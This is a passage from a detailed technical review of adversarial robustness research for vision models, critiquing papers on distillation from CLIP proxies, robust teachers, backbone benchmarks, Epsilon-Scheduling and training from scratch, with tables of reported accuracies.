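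The PGD-10 figures come from the same weak test that made PMG-AFT look better than it was. Under AutoAttack, HPT-GPD loses two thirds of that robust accuracy, leaving a modest amount. Wang and colleagues originally measured 17.91% for PMG-AFT and 10.33% for TeCoA in what is probably a very similar test, since undefended CLIP scores 1.74% in both papers. By these figures, HPT-GPD would be about level with TeCoA and well behind PMG-AFT. HPT-GPD's lead under AutoAttack is uncertain until someone finds out whether the rerun of PMG-AFT went badly or the original result was too high.

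It is also unclear how much of the improvement in clean accuracy depends on the proxy. Repeatedly averaging the weights with a model close to the original CLIP could help many methods, but the ablation doesn't test the averaging separately.

The theoretical argument for the method is unsound because Fu and colleagues bound the target's total error by assuming that the KL divergence obeys the triangle inequality. Under that inequality, the divergence between two distributions could never exceed the sum of the divergences through an intermediate one. But for a two-class prediction, the divergence of 50% from 25% is 0.14 and the divergence of 25% from 10% is 0.09, which add up to 0.23, while the divergence of 50% from 10% is 0.51.

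### Is proxy robustness a kind of robustness?

One objection is that the proxy isn't robust. A white-box attack defeats a standard ViT-B/16 as easily as any other standard CLIP model. "Proxy robustness" only means that attacks made on one CLIP model transfer poorly to another, and a defence based on poor transfer fails once the attacker targets the model in use.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues support the objection. A ViT-B/32 distilled from the proxy on clean images scored 11.72% under attack, below the original CLIP's 17.38%. If the proxy were robust, this distillation should have transferred some robustness, as distillation from the robust ResNet-18 did in 2019. An ensemble of the two standard models scored 18.07%. The target became more robust only when it was trained on attacks against itself.

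HPT can still be a sensible method. Its target trains on such attacks, and the main tests attack the target directly, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping the proxy secret. The attacks transfer poorly to the proxy, so its labels for attacked images are mostly right. Calling this a transfer of robustness is misleading, because the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning and the proxy supplies the labels. Fu and colleagues cite ARD as evidence that non-robust teachers lead to non-robust students among traditional classifiers, but the appendix to the ARD paper had already reported standard teachers in the same role as the proxy.

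A simpler way to get correct labels is to give the proxy the clean image, as the warm-up does. Fu and colleagues don't test this in the second stage, so their results don't show whether the attacked image works better there.

They also tested an "adaptive" attack that uses the gradients of both models. Accuracy was 42.48% under this attack and 35.16% under the ordinary one, so the adaptive attack was weaker. The final prediction comes only from the target, and including the proxy's gradients diverts the attack from it.

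Attacks can transfer well between models other than CLIP. When Fu and colleagues attacked a small ResNet and showed the images to six other ordinary classifiers, their accuracy fell from 84–93% to 6–15%. A proxy of that kind would mislabel most attacked images. Fu and colleagues conjecture that contrastive training on images and text leaves more room for CLIP models to differ from one another.

### Robustness to sketches is a different matter

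In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) also distil from a standard CLIP model and use adversarial examples. Their method, Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD), is meant to help classifiers recognize objects in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches and paintings, rather than to defend against attacks.

DAD creates adversarial images by attacking the *teacher*, a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, and passes them through VQGAN, a generative model that rebuilds an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual pieces. This turns the perturbation into a visible change. DAD keeps only the images that the teacher still classifies correctly, and the student learns to match the teacher on both these and the originals. The attacks run once, before training, so the whole procedure takes only about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

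For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, DAD raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 29.2% to 46.1% and on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R from 39.5% to 65.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same, at 79.6% with DAD and 79.9% without it. These gains are large, but they were all measured on images that had not been perturbed to fool the student.

A student can learn robustness to distribution shift from CLIP's outputs, but not adversarial robustness. Plain distillation from CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs gave a student 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. CLIP recognizes such images well, so its outputs contain useful information for that task. The student can't learn to resist attacks from them because CLIP has almost no resistance itself.

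### What makes a good teacher

If a standard teacher is good enough to supply targets, a very robust one should be better still. Two studies of robust teachers found that this is often wrong. In the first, Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled public robust models into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD. These are four of the teachers:

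| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student's fall from its peak (PGD-20) | Student's attacks still effective on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |

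The most robust of the four teachers, from Bartoldson and colleagues, produced a student eight points worse than the least robust teacher's student. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest teacher produced the worst student.

The last column, which gives the best clue, must include attacks that don't change the teacher's answer, because a teacher fooled by 98% of a student's attacks would hardly be robust. The good teachers mostly still classify the student's attacked images correctly but become less sure of them. The bad ones stay almost certain, so their outputs are close to plain labels and the student overfits late in training, as in ordinary adversarial training. When Lee and Chung gradually mixed the true label into a good teacher's outputs, the student became less stable and overfitted more, which is evidence that the teacher's certainty causes the problem.

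Lee and Chung's follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), traces the damage to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture with six adversarial methods and looked for "unlearnable" images, which all 60 got wrong under attack. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and only 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can therefore robustly classify thousands of images that a small student can't.

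A two-class example shows why the teacher's certainty matters on such images. If the student gives the correct class probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score is $p-q$. Suppose the student can't find any robust pattern in the image, so $p$ is 0.5.

- A certain teacher has q ≈ 1. The gradient is −0.5 and keeps pushing until the student memorizes some accidental detail of that one image. An attacker can later exploit its sensitivity to such details.
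- An unsure teacher has q = 0.5. The gradient is zero, and the student leaves the image alone.

Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network that can't represent one of two robust features. The network's error under attack on new, learnable examples approaches zero with the unsure teacher but stays at about one half or higher with the certain teacher, because distillation from the certain teacher behaves almost exactly like adversarial training on the labels.

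They turned this into a test for choosing a teacher, which measures the teacher's average entropy on training images that one ordinary adversarially trained network gets wrong. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. With a teacher scoring 0.059, students from five distillation methods averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a teacher scoring 1.882, they averaged 50.59%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher too. Results differed much more between the two teachers than among the five methods.

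Both studies used only adversarially trained teachers, so we can only infer how far the lesson applies to standard teachers. A standard network usually gives one class nearly all the probability on its training images, so its targets should act much like the labels if it receives only clean images. That would explain why standard teachers neither helped nor hurt robustness much on CIFAR-10. It also suggests that their targets need softening, which the CIFAR experiments did in two ways. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30, and Maroto and colleagues stopped training the standard teacher after 20 epochs.

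The feedback term in APD may have a similar effect. Where an attack makes the student's predictions less certain, the term makes the teacher's less certain too, and less certain teachers do better on the entropy test. Nobody has measured the entropy of APD's teacher, but such an effect would explain why that teacher works better than a frozen one.

HPT is harder to reconcile with Lee and Chung's 2025 study. Fu and colleagues look for a proxy that the student's attacks barely affect, but Lee and Chung found that the best students came from teachers that those attacks still affected. Both findings can hold if a good teacher still gives the right answer under the student's attacks, but with less confidence. The two papers also address different problems, since Lee and Chung studied small networks that overfit while learning CIFAR-10, whereas a pretrained CLIP model in a short fine-tuning run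 is more likely to forget what it learned in pretraining than to overfit.

For CLIP, a teacher's breadth may matter more than its robustness or uncertainty. Fu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the proxy on TinyImageNet before using it as a teacher. The target's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 31.30% to 51.88%, but its accuracy on the other datasets fell sharply, on both clean and attacked images. Fine-tuning had specialized the proxy to TinyImageNet, and distillation passed on this specialization to the target along with the robustness.

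## 2025: standard starting points re-examined

When researchers fine-tune CLIP, they mainly want to keep what the model already knows. A classifier for a fixed task also has to learn new classes. For these classifiers, the advice from 2023 was still to start from a robust model. Two papers from 2025, with six authors in common, tested this advice on many more standard models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, from August, compared 40 pretrained models. Standard models ranked highest after 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. In September, Ngnawé and colleagues reported that standard models often barely learn the task during adversarial fine-tuning, and that gradually raising the perturbation budget prevents most of the damage.

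### A benchmark of 40 starting points

The 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* have between 5 and 90 million weights. Thirty-five had standard pretraining, ranging from ordinary ImageNet classification to CLIP training on two billion image-text pairs. The other five had adversarial pretraining on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

The benchmark combined each backbone with two losses, classic adversarial training and TRADES with β = 1. Both used ten steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD at 4/255. The three training protocols were full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. Training each of the resulting 240 combinations on six small datasets (Caltech101, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Cars and a set of satellite images) gave 1,440 classifiers.

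Each classifier then faced five test conditions:

- unchanged images;
- AutoAttack at 4/255, the threat it was trained for;
- AutoAttack with a limit of 2 on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes;
- AutoAttack with a limit of 75 on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes;
- common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow.

Training never included the last three, and resistance to one kind of disturbance often does not carry over to another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, fine-tuned a standard ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy ImageNet images and found that gains on one family of corruptions did not extend to others.

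The attacks may have been weaker than the full AutoAttack. The benchmark apparently rotated through AutoAttack's four attacks from one test image to the next, which would mean each image faced only one of them instead of all four.

### How the ranking works

The main ranking uses a Borda count, a voting method. Each pair of a dataset and a test condition acts as a voter, so there are 30 voters. Voter v ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and loss within one protocol by accuracy. The score of combination i is

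$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

where $m_v$ is the number of distinct places on that voter's list, 80 if there are no ties. Third place out of 80 therefore earns 77 points, and the highest possible total is 2,370. The benchmark also adds up the 30 accuracies. Dividing that sum by 30 gives an average accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

These are some of the top ten places after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. All ten used TRADES.

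| Place | Backbone | Pretraining | Borda score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | Standard, 22,000-class ImageNet | 2,281 | 66.0% |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Standard, 12,000-class, then 1,000-class ImageNet | 2,127 | 62.5% |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, two billion image-text pairs | 2,067 | 64.7% |
| 8 | Swin-B | Standard, 22,000-class, then 1,000-class ImageNet | 1,990 | 60.2% |
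| 9 | ConvNeXt-B | Robust, 1,000-class ImageNet | 1,974 | 55.4% |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-B | Standard, 1,000-class ImageNet | 1,938 | 54.7% |

Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets, although most recent work on robustness favours transformers. CoAtNet-2, which came second, mixes convolution with attention.

All eight backbones ahead of the best robust one had seen more pretraining data than the 1,000-class ImageNet, so their lead may come from the data. Five architectures appear in both a standard and a robust version pretrained on that same ImageNet, which makes for a fairer comparison. These are their average accuracies after 50 epochs with TRADES:

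| Backbone | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T (a smaller version) | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-S (a small transformer) | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |

Robust pretraining does better in three of the five comparisons, one of them by less than a point. The two large gaps are in opposite directions, and I would not conclude much from either, because the models' training recipes also differ.

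Twelve of the ranking's 30 votes concern clean or corrupted images rather than attacks, and accuracy on corrupted images closely followed clean accuracy. A standard model with excellent clean accuracy can therefore place high even if a robust model withstands attacks at 4/255 better.

The evidence for the benchmark's advice to change losses between robust pretraining and fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. On five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust backbone used a different loss from pretraining. But all five robust backbones were pretrained with classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which usually helped standard backbones too.

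### Short training and frozen backbones

Robustly pretrained models took the first four places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the first eight in linear probing. The linear probing result agrees with earlier experiments on frozen backbones by Hua and colleagues.

Five epochs amount to only about five to 35 weight updates, because the benchmark updates the weights about once every thousand images and its training sets contain 1,020 to 6,922 images. The best average accuracy after five epochs was 25.8%, compared with 66.0% after 50.

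The Borda count also produces odd rankings when most networks do badly. In linear probing with TRADES, EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, ranked tenth. Its 30 accuracies total 0.54, while random guessing on these datasets would total about 0.55. It still ranked just above a standard Swin-B with an average accuracy of 26.7%.

The likely reason is that 18 of the 30 votes concern attacks, which usually reduce the accuracy of linear heads on standard backbones to almost zero. Attacks can't change the output of a network that gives every image the same answer, so it keeps its accuracy of about 1% and wins those votes.

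Robust backbones still have the highest average accuracy in both protocols, but their lead is smaller. After five epochs, a robust ConvNeXt-T averages 25.8% and a standard Swin-B 24.2%. In linear probing, a robust DeiT-S averages 30.4%, and the next three models are standard ones at 26–27%. Most of the standard models' average probably comes from accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

Linear probing is still useful for choosing a backbone. With TRADES, it predicted the results of 50 epochs of full fine-tuning better than five epochs of full fine-tuning did.

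### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues studied how much ordinary performance a standard model keeps after adversarial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned every weight of a Swin-B and a ViT-B, both with standard pretraining, using classic adversarial training on five datasets at budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Four of the datasets require fine distinctions between bird species (CUB), dog breeds, car models or aircraft variants. The fifth, Caltech256, contains varied objects.

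The paper uses "suboptimal transfer" to mean clean accuracy far below what ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reaches. Even at a perturbation size of 1/255, clean accuracy dropped by up to 14%. At 4/255 it dropped by at least 10% in every case, and in the worst cases the network hardly learned the task.

The dataset mattered more than the backbone. Performance dropped least on Caltech256 and most on Aircraft. But difficulty also depended on the backbone, since the bird dataset was easier than the dog dataset for Swin and harder for ViT.

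In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In 50-epoch runs of adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets caused longer delays, and some runs never passed 5%.

Such a delay is plausible because an attack can change an image's features more than those features differ between two kinds of aircraft. Images with the same label can then have such different features that the new head has almost nothing consistent to learn from, and the backbone gets a poor training signal through the head.

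The length of the delay and the loss of clean accuracy had a correlation above 0.9. This is weaker evidence that the delay causes the loss than it sounds, because both numbers come from the same accuracy curve. A run that never passes 5% automatically has the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

### Epsilon-Scheduling

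Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first. With a target budget $\varepsilon_g$, the budget in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_g\cdot\min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\Big)\Big)$$

with $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ in a run of 50 epochs. There is no attack until epoch 12. The budget then rises in a straight line and stays at its full value from epoch 37. For a target of 4/255, it is 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and 2.88/255 at epoch 30.

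Both values come from Swin on Aircraft, the worst case in the first experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy there at epoch 11, and the average delay with a fixed budget lasted until about epoch 37. Ngnawé and colleagues used the same two values everywhere.

The schedule should also require less compute. With a seven-step attack, it requires 316 forward and backward passes per image if the code skips the attack while the budget is zero, compared with 400 for 50 adversarial epochs.

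The main experiment covered six standard backbones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten steps of self-adjusting PGD at 4/255:

| Backbone and budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars | CUB (birds) | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, fixed | 6.4 / 2.8 | 68.1 / 41.6 | 12.7 / 4.9 | 42.8 / 15.1 | 56.4 / 20.0 |
| ViT-B, scheduled | 58.6 / 13.2 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 73.4 / 19.1 | 73.4 / 23.6 | 70.7 / 15.7 |
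| Swin-B, fixed | 7.7 / 4.8 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 60.2 / 29.7 | 72.3 / 41.9 | 61.9 / 26.9 |
| Swin-B, scheduled | 73.8 / 32.0 | 85.4 / 56.4 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 72.7 / 24.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 | 76.3 / 47.1 | 68.9 / 31.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, scheduled | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 85.2 / 45.0 | 78.4 / 26.3 |
| ResNet-50, fixed | 8.4 / 2.9 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 4.2 / 2.9 | 49.2 / 19.4 | 57.1 / 19.8 |
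| ResNet-50, scheduled | 53.1 / 11.1 | 76.6 / 34.7 | 70.0 / 19.3 | 70.1 / 19.6 | 69.1 / 15.9 |
| CLIP-ViT, fixed | 5.0 / 3.3 | 31.9 / 15.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 14.0 / 3.6 | 7.9 / 3.3 |
| CLIP-ViT, scheduled | 69.8 / 33.9 | 74.8 / 46.6 | 86.7 / 58.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 | 63.2 / 20.9 |
| CLIP-ConvNeXt, fixed | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 28.9 / 14.3 | 23.9 / 11.3 |
| CLIP-ConvNeXt, scheduled | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 | 79.1 / 42.1 | 70.9 / 25.9 |

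Scheduling the budget raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases, and the average rose from 38.2% to 76.2%. Average robust accuracy rose from 20.6% to 36.0%. Every backbone failed on Aircraft with a fixed budget, but none failed with the schedule.

The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 cases. In all nine, the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet labels and the fixed-budget run learned the task reasonably well. The largest differences were about five points, for ConvNeXt-B on Dogs and ResNet-50 on Caltech256. A scheduled run trains at the full budget only in its last quarter, which probably reduces robustness somewhat when there is no collapse to prevent.

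The schedule made the most difference to the two CLIP models. They had the lowest average robust accuracy of the six backbones with a fixed budget, but with the schedule CLIP-ConvNeXt had the highest, and CLIP-ViT far outperformed the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet labels. Hua and colleagues had found CLIP a poor starting point, but they trained it at a fixed 8/255, so their result is probably due more to the abrupt start than to CLIP's features.

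At 8/255, scheduling raised average clean accuracy from 19.4% to 69.3% and average robust accuracy from 8.2% to 21.7%. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in only three cases. The scheduled networks learned their tasks but still resisted attacks poorly, especially on Dogs, where average robust accuracy was 8.6%.

Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for Swin on Aircraft and Cars. At 4/255, the scheduled networks' accuracy fell slightly, from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars. The drops at 8/255 were similar. This is reassuring for Swin, but nobody has run AutoAttack on the CLIP models, which showed the largest gains.

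### Which part of the schedule matters

Ngnawé and colleagues varied both turning points for Swin on Cars at 4/255:

| No attack before | Full budget from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
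| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 (default) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

(The fixed-budget row gives 31.9% robust accuracy where the main experiment gives 29.7%, with no explanation. At 8/255, two tables disagree even on its clean accuracy, 6.5% against 13.2%.)

Raising the budget gradually matters most. When a network was trained for twelve ordinary epochs and then switched straight to the full budget, its accuracy fell to 1.9% and never recovered. Making the same jump after five epochs avoided this at 4/255, but at 8/255 that network also failed. Gupta and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in 2020, when switching to adversarial examples late in training made their results worse.

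Raising the perturbation budget steadily from the first epoch to the last, with no phase of ordinary fine-tuning, already recovered most of the clean accuracy. The default schedule isn't the best one for this case, since reaching the full budget at epoch 25 or 30 gave four or five more points of robust accuracy with a small loss of clean accuracy. An automatic version, based on when validation accuracy levels off, also prevented the collapse but did somewhat less well than the default overall.

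The order of the perturbation budgets matters as well as their average. When each epoch's budget was drawn at random between zero and the target, CLIP-ConvNeXt on Cars reached only 8.1% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy, compared with 90.9% and 74.1% with the schedule. Random draws often put large perturbations in the early epochs, when the network is least able to handle them.

The conflict that Xu and colleagues found between clean and adversarial gradients may explain these results. Ngnawé and colleagues saw signs of this conflict in the losses of Swin on Cars. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. With a fixed budget, neither loss fell much for about 20 epochs. In the scheduled run, the losses first changed as they did in ordinary fine-tuning, then the adversarial loss fell while the clean loss stayed low. By epoch 37, the scheduled run had an adversarial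 loss comparable to that of the fixed-budget run and a much lower clean loss, so it had apparently reached a different local minimum.

Before 2025, other groups had tried raising the perturbation budget during adversarial training from random weights, which clearly helped vision transformers but did little for ResNets. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, it helped both. A bad start does more harm to a pretrained network because early attacks can ruin the useful features it begins with.

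The Imagenette results fit this account. Swin had already learned Imagenette's ten classes in pretraining, and it reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy at a fixed 4/255. Scheduling raised these only to 98.6% and 85.5%.

### Expected robustness

Two networks can have similar accuracy at the full budget and very different accuracy below it. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

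$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon$ is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is clean accuracy. In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule).

Suppose the target is 2/255 and network A has 80% clean accuracy, 60% at 1/255 and 30% at 2/255. The average is (80 + 60)/2 = 70% over the first interval and (60 + 30)/2 = 45% over the second. Expected robustness is the mean of the two, 57.5%.

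| | Clean | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 60% | 30% | 57.5% |
| Network B | 60% | 58% | 52% | 57.0% |

Network A scores slightly higher than network B, but at the full budget it fails on 70% of images, compared with 48% for B. B is the safer choice against a deliberate attacker, who can use the full budget every time. The measure suits settings where perturbations of unknown size occur at random, but real attackers seldom behave that way.

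The weights make the problem worse at larger targets. Accuracy at the full budget counts for one eighth of the result when the target is 4/255 and one sixteenth when it is 8/255.

Scheduling reportedly improves expected robustness in all 30 cases at both budgets, but this average can rise even when accuracy falls at a given perturbation size. For ConvNeXt-B on Dogs, scheduling lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3% but raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%. The improvement comes from clean images and small perturbations. Anyone choosing a model needs the accuracy at each budget as well as the average.

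### Robust backbones usually stay ahead

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust versions of four architectures. On Cars, the robust accuracies at 4/255 were:

| Backbone | Standard start, fixed budget | Standard start, scheduled | Robust start, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.9% | 19.1% | 49.3% |
| Swin-B | 29.7% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 43.2% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% | 19.3% | 45.8% |

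Scheduling closes between about a third and three fifths of the gap in robustness and nearly all of the gap in clean accuracy. On clean images, the scheduled standard Swin-B reached 84.7% and the robust one 83.1%, while the corresponding ResNet-50 figures were 70.0% and 72.1%. A standard start therefore no longer prevents a network from learning the task, but a robust start still gives more protection at the full budget.

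CLIP-ConvNeXt on Cars is the exception. Its robust accuracy is 74.1%, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt-B. Its expected robustness at 8/255 is also higher (77.1%, against 67.5% for the robust model with a fixed budget and 70.4% with the schedule). CLIP-ConvNeXt was pretrained on two billion captioned images, many of which probably show cars and have captions that name the car model. The robust ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on far fewer images, so the result is stronger evidence about breadth of pretraining than about robustness. The comparison also leaves out robust models pretrained on web-scale data.

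The exception doesn't extend to every task. On Aircraft at 4/255, the robust ConvNeXt-B has an expected robustness of 70.7%, ahead of CLIP-ConvNeXt's 67.9%.

Scheduling is less useful when the starting model is already robust. For the robust Swin-B on Cars at 4/255, scheduling raised clean accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 60.1% to 54.2%. At 8/255, however, it raised robust accuracy from 31.9% to 39.1%. Starting at the full target budget may therefore be too abrupt even for a robust model if that budget is large enough.

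### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Standard models fine-tuned at a fixed 4/255 lead a ranking in the benchmark paper but often fail in the paper by Ngnawé and colleagues. The benchmark includes all six of Ngnawé and colleagues' standard backbones, and both papers use Aircraft and Cars.

The loss is probably the most important difference. Every leading entry in the benchmark used TRADES, while Ngnawé and colleagues used classic adversarial training. The clean-image term in TRADES lets the network start learning the classes from undisturbed features at the first step. The robustness term has little effect at first because a new head produces nearly the same output for every input, so TRADES may itself act as a mild schedule.

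The benchmark's figures support this. The table gives average accuracy over its six datasets and five test conditions after 50 epochs, next to the average gain in clean accuracy from Epsilon-Scheduling at 4/255:

| Backbone | Classic loss | TRADES | Gain from TRADES | Gain in clean accuracy from scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 37.7% | 41.7% | 4.0 points | 33.7 points |
| Swin-B | 55.9% | 60.2% | 4.3 points | 23.4 points |
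| ConvNeXt-B | 50.4% | 56.7% | 6.3 points | 22.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3% | 29.6% | 3.3 points | 30.5 points |
| CLIP-ViT | 28.5% | 42.8% | 14.3 points | 61.0 points |
| CLIP-ConvNeXt | 51.4% | 64.7% | 13.3 points | 56.7 points |

The two CLIP models gain by far the most from either change. The gains are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared, but the shared pattern suggests that both changes fix the same problem.

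Tuning is another difference. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gave the backbone and the head separate learning rates, and chose them by the loss used in training. A random head needs large updates, while a pretrained backbone can lose its features to them. Ngnawé and colleagues describe a single learning rate, chosen by clean accuracy in fixed-budget runs and then reused for the schedule. That choice should favour the fixed budget. However, the search method stops weak runs early, and in a fixed-budget run accuracy can stay near chance for 25 epochs, so the search may have had little to go on. (The search times, 140 minutes in the benchmark and 30 in the later paper, are hard to compare because the later paper used much faster graphics cards.)

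The scoring also matters because the benchmark adds up results from six datasets, so a network that collapsed on Aircraft could still have a respectable average. The later paper reports each dataset separately, and four of its five are fine-grained.

Neither paper tested both losses, with and without the schedule, under the benchmark's separate learning rates. It is therefore still unclear how much of the schedule's large gain would remain against TRADES with a well-tuned fixed budget.

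The schedule paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, but there seems to be no independent test of the method yet. The paper also reports no experiments with LoRA or other parameter-efficient methods, where Hua and colleagues saw standard models fail most completely.

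## 2025 to 2026: comparison with robust training from scratch

For a classifier with a fixed task, robust training from scratch means starting adversarial training from random weights instead of pretrained ones. On ImageNet, the evidence favours starting from standard pretrained weights. For a foundation model such as CLIP, training from scratch means using adversarially perturbed images throughout pretraining. On CLIP, this performs much better than adversarial fine-tuning, but it took several hundred times as much computation.

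### Random and standard starts on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained several small networks adversarially for 50 epochs at 4/255, using a two-step attack. Each network started once from random weights and once from a finished standard classifier, trained on the same ImageNet images. The ConvStem variant replaces the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

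| Network | Random start | Standard start | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% / 37.1% | 69.4% / 41.6% | 4.5 points |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% / 31.7% | 68.0% / 38.9% | 7.2 points |
| ViT-S | 61.5% / 31.8% | 66.8% / 39.1% | 7.3 points |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 62.8% / 34.4% | 71.2% / 44.3% | 9.9 points |

The standard classifiers had seen no extra images, so extra data can't explain the gain. Singh and colleagues attribute it to easier optimization, since adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely and a network that already classifies clean images well gets through the early stages more easily. These networks also didn't have to learn new classes under attack, a task at which many of the standard models that Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned failed.

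Starting from standard weights also made it possible to use heavy data augmentation, such as blending two images or erasing part of one. A ConvNeXt trained this way from random weights failed, but from standard weights, augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy to 46.5%, and extending training to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%. Starting from a model pretrained on the larger, 22,000-class ImageNet did not help further, possibly because ImageNet already has enough images. Such models did very well on the small datasets of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

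The comparison omits the computation used to train the standard classifier, which favours the standard start. The advantage may also shrink in longer runs. A ViT-B trained for 50 epochs from standard weights reached 50.0%, while another group's ViT-B, apparently trained from random weights, reached 53.5% after 300 epochs. With ConvStem and 250 epochs, the standard start reached 54.7%, but ConvStem alone had added 2.6 points at 50 epochs. A standard start clearly saves training time, but it is less clear that it produces a more robust network in the end.

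Singh and colleagues also reached larger budgets in stages. They took a ConvNeXt-B that was already robust at 4/255 and trained it for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose from 30.4% to 33.2%, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%. XCiT-L, a somewhat larger transformer trained at 8/255 from the beginning, reached 28.7% under AutoAttack. The ConvNeXt was already ahead before the extra epochs, so its architecture and earlier training probably matter more here than the staging.

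### The RobustBench standings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended models by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has found. These are some of the leading ImageNet entries at 4/255, as of May 2026:

| Place | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
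| 2 | Swin-L, from a 2023 benchmarking study | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L, from the same study | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, from Singh and colleagues | 77.00% | 57.70% |

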